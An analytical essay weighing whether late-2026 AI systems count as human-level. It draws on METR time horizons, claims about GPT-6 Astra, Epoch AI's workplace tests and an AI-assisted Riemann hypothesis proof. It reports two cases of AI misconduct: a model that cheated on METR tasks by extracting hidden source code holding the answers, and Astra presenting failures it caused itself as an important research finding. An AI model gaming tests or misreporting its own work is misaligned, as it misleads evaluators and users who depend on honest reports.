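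Maudlin and Vannacci disagree with Chen and colleagues about how current systems reach their answers, and more test results wouldn't change their minds. But McCarthy didn't require a human-level program to work like a human mind, and the usual meaning of "human-level AI" doesn't either. The mechanism still matters for predicting how a system will behave outside the tests. A machine that reaches its answers in an unfamiliar way may also fail where we don't expect it to, so we need to test it more widely than we would test a person.

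### METR's time horizons

Some of the most widely quoted evidence comes from METR, which measures the length of the tasks an AI model can complete. Length here means the time a skilled person takes to do the task, not the time the model spends on it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, which METR calls the 50% time horizon.

METR pays people to do the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model several times on each task and fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

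chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a human needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon (the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success), and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 3-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 48-hour one.

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these approximate horizons.

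| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

This is major progress, but a horizon of 12 hours doesn't mean that a model can do everything a person can do in 12 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have clear instructions, and a computer can mark the answers. METR expects horizons in other kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

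The people METR hires are specialists with about five years' experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they don't know the project beforehand, so METR compares the models with a new hire or a freelancer rather than with someone who has worked on the same software for years and could finish much sooner.

We also can't tell from the horizon when a model matches these specialists. METR generally bases a task's length on how long people's successful attempts took. If a third of the specialists gave up on a 12-hour task, its length wouldn't reflect those failures. A model that completes half of such tasks might be slightly worse than the specialists or much worse, and we would need the specialists' success rate to know which.

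Models perform very unevenly even on tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, a pattern that an average success rate doesn't show.

Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of people. If those people were unusually slow, METR would have overestimated every model's horizon. This would seriously weaken the claim that a model can do 12 hours of work, but it would affect the trend less. If everyone took twice as long as they should have, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the time it takes horizons to double would stay the same.

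METR's newer measurements are also much less certain. Lee reports that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to find an upper limit. METR now warns that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable.

Cheating makes the problem worse. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating attempts. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

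There is some evidence that models do worse in ordinary use. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks models complete inside those companies are far shorter than METR's chart suggests. He finds that the length of tasks models could complete with 80% success inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predict. This is a useful check, but employees may give a better model harder and vaguer work, which would hide some of its improvement. METR also found that models did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it.

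### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

The most prominent claims came in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, CEO of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman spoke of "the AGI era". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

The same analysis lists OpenAI's own figures for Astra, including 97.6% on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows. By November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had raised the best AutomationBench score to 53.9%, according to Hindustan Times. It is fairly safe to conclude that these models are far better than people at mathematics, because hardly anyone could solve those problems. We can't tell whether they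 are worse than people at office work without knowing how office workers score on the same tasks.

It is also easy to credit one system with another's achievements. Around the time of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed proof resolving a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. AGI Society rightly warns against counting the proof as Astra's achievement. Otherwise, a claim that "AI" is human-level can come to describe the Kludge AI again, by combining the best result any system ever got on each task.

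ARC Prize, whose games produced the most striking result, declined to call Astra an AGI. The foundation had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score wouldn't be proof of AGI, so it didn't change its standard after seeing the result. It is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI improving itself. These may be useful, but most people have never made an important innovation, so a machine could fail such a test and still be as capable as a typical person.

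Gary Marcus answered Huang with a test that he and Miles Brundage had proposed. It consists of ten very different tasks, and they would take success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. This rule is based on the share of tasks a system can do, so Marcus would apparently accept behaviour as strong evidence if it were varied enough, even though he and his co-authors criticise others for judging intelligence by behaviour.

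Even the people who promoted the term AGI disagree about Astra and its competitors. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that we had AGI as soon as machines acquired language, because people could then ask them to do an open-ended range of tasks. His argument is about generality, not level of ability. Joscha Bach is concerned with how a system learns, and thinks a truly intelligent one shouldn't need to read the whole internet. Ben Goertzel finds that Astra works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. A machine that could do everything Goertzel does, and faster, would be an excellent candidate for human-level AI, but he didn't say Astra could do everything he does.

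### Ordinary work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards Epoch would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task, and a person who submitted work at 65% would have to redo it.

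In a small research experiment, Astra set such a low limit on the length of answers that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples to follow when designing a chart in Epoch's style, but it included far too much information. The models did better at programming and data analysis, where it is clearer what counts as a good result.

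The score slightly understates the models' abilities, because Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task after Fable 5.1 became good enough to do it. If every task a model masters is removed, only tasks it fails will remain. Newer models still didn't change the overall verdict. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that neither of these models, nor any of four others, met Epoch's standard for employees.

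That standard is also much higher than an ordinary adult's ability. Epoch's researchers and designers are professionals, and most people would probably produce a worse experiment than Astra's and a worse chart than Fable's. The results are good evidence that the models can't yet replace Epoch's staff, but they don't show that the models are less capable than the typical person.

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, written by an entrepreneurship professor for One Useful Thing, gives a more favourable verdict. It asks whether AI is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer, and answers "almost". With a single prompt, Fable 5.2 worked out how to control a small keyboard and wrote six games for it. It also produced a business plan that would have impressed the professor if a team of MBA students had written it.

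He then asked it for an original research paper. Fable found that company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. He thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But it was 182 pages long, because the model answered every criticism with more analysis and never cut anything. He had also told it to register its hypothesis and methods in advance, and it didn't. These are one person's informal tests, and he notes that nobody has fully checked the paper's results.

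### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture closely connected with how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. thezvi writes in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

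This seems to be the kind of breakthrough that Chen and colleagues put in their superhuman tier. It also weakens one of Quattrociocchi and colleagues' arguments. They discounted earlier AI proofs partly because some unsolved problems are merely obscure, which the Riemann hypothesis is not. But a human mathematician shares the credit, and VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that people still chose the problems and supplied the initial strategies in the recent wave of discoveries.

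Two days after the announcement, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. Yann LeCun replied that we still don't have cars that can drive themselves in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*. LeCun's comparison is a little unfair, because by then a 17-year-old has spent about 100,000 waking hours learning how the world works. It is still a good reply to Musk, since a superintelligence has to exceed people in virtually all domains, but not to someone who claims only rough competence, because plenty of intelligent people can't drive. A great proof doesn't establish rough competence either, for the same reason that Deep Blue's victory didn't.

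### Three readings of "human-level"

*Nature* gave the essay by Chen and colleagues a title that asks whether AI already has human-level intelligence. *Turing cycles*, a blog post about the essay, argues that human-level intelligence is a mixed collection of abilities, so AI has it in one sense but not in another. That's true, but some of the answers are fairly clear once we choose a sense.

If a system must match people at every task, no current system qualifies, because a single clear failure is enough to rule one out and Epoch found several. This would remain true after a good deal of further progress. The standard is also a poor measure of how capable the systems are, because no individual person would meet it either.

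If a system only has to *perform* roughly as well as people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, the best models of late 2026 very probably qualify when compared with an ordinary adult doing self-contained tasks on a computer. They write, program, calculate and explain better than most people, and their odd mistakes don't disqualify them unless the combination rule is very strict. They don't yet qualify when compared with trained professionals doing their whole jobs. So Chen and colleagues can be right about ordinary adults while their critics are right about professionals.

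Learning is harder to judge. Chen and colleagues say that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took one year. This is a fair reply if we only care about performance, but not on Chollet's definition, which counts a model's training against it. Even if we count only what a model needs once it meets a new task, Astra has matched people only on short games. ARC Prize's standard requires matching people across the full range of skills they acquire, and nobody has shown that.

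The case that current systems are human-level AI in the usual sense is strong but incomplete, because that sense requires learning as well as performing. None of these tests gave one broad set of tasks to both a model and a representative sample of adults. None of them measured how a system does over months in the same job, where a person would learn which customers complain and which rules people ignore. A company could test this by giving a model and several new employees the same unfamiliar job for three months and recording how much help each still needed at the end.
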